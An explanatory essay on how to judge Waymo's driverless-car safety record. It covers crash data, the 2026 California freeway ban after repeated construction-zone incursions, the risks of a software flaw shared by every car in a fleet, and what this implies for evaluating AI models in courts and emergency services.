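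Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the national traffic death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. That rate is also a poor match for Waymo's because it covers freeways and country roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

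The company has tried to fill the gap by simulating real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software doesn't repeat people's worst mistakes, but the simulations can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make, because every case began with a human driver's crash.

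If the cars are safer, waiting for certainty about deaths would also lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Reimer sets a higher standard. He told Sataua that the cars have to be "magnitudes safer" for companies to expand. An 82% reduction means about one-sixth as many injury crashes, which is close to one order of magnitude, so the cars may come near to meeting both standards on city streets.

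### Construction zones and the freeway ban

None of this evidence applies to freeways. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 and has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

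Waymo had already tried to fix this recurring problem. After similar incidents in May, it paused freeway rides nationwide, made changes and gradually resumed them from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. After the November ban, the company again stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To resume driverless freeway rides in California, it must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

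Waymo says that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. In July, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, had told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". That is good advice for city streets, where the data exist. It doesn't help on freeways, where a regulator who waited for enough injuries to calculate a rate would leave road workers at risk in the meantime. Repeated near misses of the same kind, after an attempted repair, seem a good enough reason to stop.

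The regulator also banned the cars only in the conditions where they had shown a specific weakness. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, where its record is strong.

### When every car has the same flaw

In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Both cars ran the same software, whereas a second human driver would have had different habits and might have avoided the first driver's mistake. In February 2024, the company recalled the software on 444 cars, which meant replacing it with a corrected version.

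Shared errors can make the worst day much worse without changing the average number of incidents. Suppose 1,000 taxis each pass one construction closure a day, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of driving into it. If their mistakes are independent, about one taxi enters a closure on a typical day. If they instead share a flaw that appears at only one closure layout in 1,000, most days pass without an incident, but when that layout appears on a busy road, every taxi that reaches it drives in until someone notices.

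This also makes a large fleet's record less informative than its mileage suggests. If 200 identical cars pass the same closure safely, the last 199 passes add little evidence about how the cars would handle a different closure. The intervals in the crash table assume that crashes happen independently, so they don't cover the risk of a flaw that nothing has triggered yet.

Because the cars share software, one repair reaches all of them, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only her own driving. But the repair has to work, and the changes made after May didn't stop the incursions.

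A bad update can spread just as fast. Suppose the fleet drives five million miles a week and an update doubles its rate of injury crashes. Over four weeks, Waymo would see about 27 of these crashes instead of the usual 13, which is very unlikely to be chance. But at the current rate, a crash with a serious injury or death would happen only about once every 18 weeks. If an update doubled that rate and left minor injuries unchanged, Waymo could take years to notice from crashes alone. It could find such a flaw sooner by looking at near misses, as the regulator did with construction zones.

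### Could courts and emergency services build a record like this?

Waymo's safety record exists partly because driving is unusually easy to measure. A crash is obvious within seconds, and minor ones happen often enough to count. The cars operate in defined areas, where decades of police records show how often people crash. Federal rules require companies to report their cars' crashes, so the worst results become public.

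Companies must report crashes, but reporting the miles their cars drive is voluntary, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS points out that nobody can therefore calculate how often other companies' driverless cars crash. It also considers the federal system too weak to monitor a large expansion, partly because researchers had to sort the reports by hand. A court service would leave the same gap if it published a model's known mistakes but not how many cases the model had decided.

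A defined area would be the easiest condition to meet for verdicts. A court could limit a model to one kind of claim under one clear rule, such as Wyoming's rule for car accidents, and publish every decision. But no later event shows that a verdict was wrong, as a crash can for a driving decision. Nobody knows how often judges are wrong in cases that no one appeals either, so even ten million verdicts wouldn't show whether the model makes fewer mistakes than judges do.

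Rare emergencies have the opposite problem, because a burst pressure vessel or a collapsed grid is obvious but happens too seldom to produce a failure rate. Even in an industry with ten comparable emergencies a year, a model would need 30 years without a failure to support a target of one failure in 100. Companies could pool their results and report near misses, which are more common than disasters. They could also use simulators, but a simulator contains only the emergencies its designers thought of. As the construction closures showed, a system can do very well on familiar roads and repeatedly fail somewhere else.

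Waymo could also start relatively safely, because a specialist behind the wheel can take over from the software during testing. This lets the company gather evidence before the car drives alone. A court could gather some similar evidence by having a model decide real cases in parallel with a judge, with no effect on the parties. In an emergency, an operator could step in as the specialist does only if there is time to notice the mistake and a working way to reverse it.
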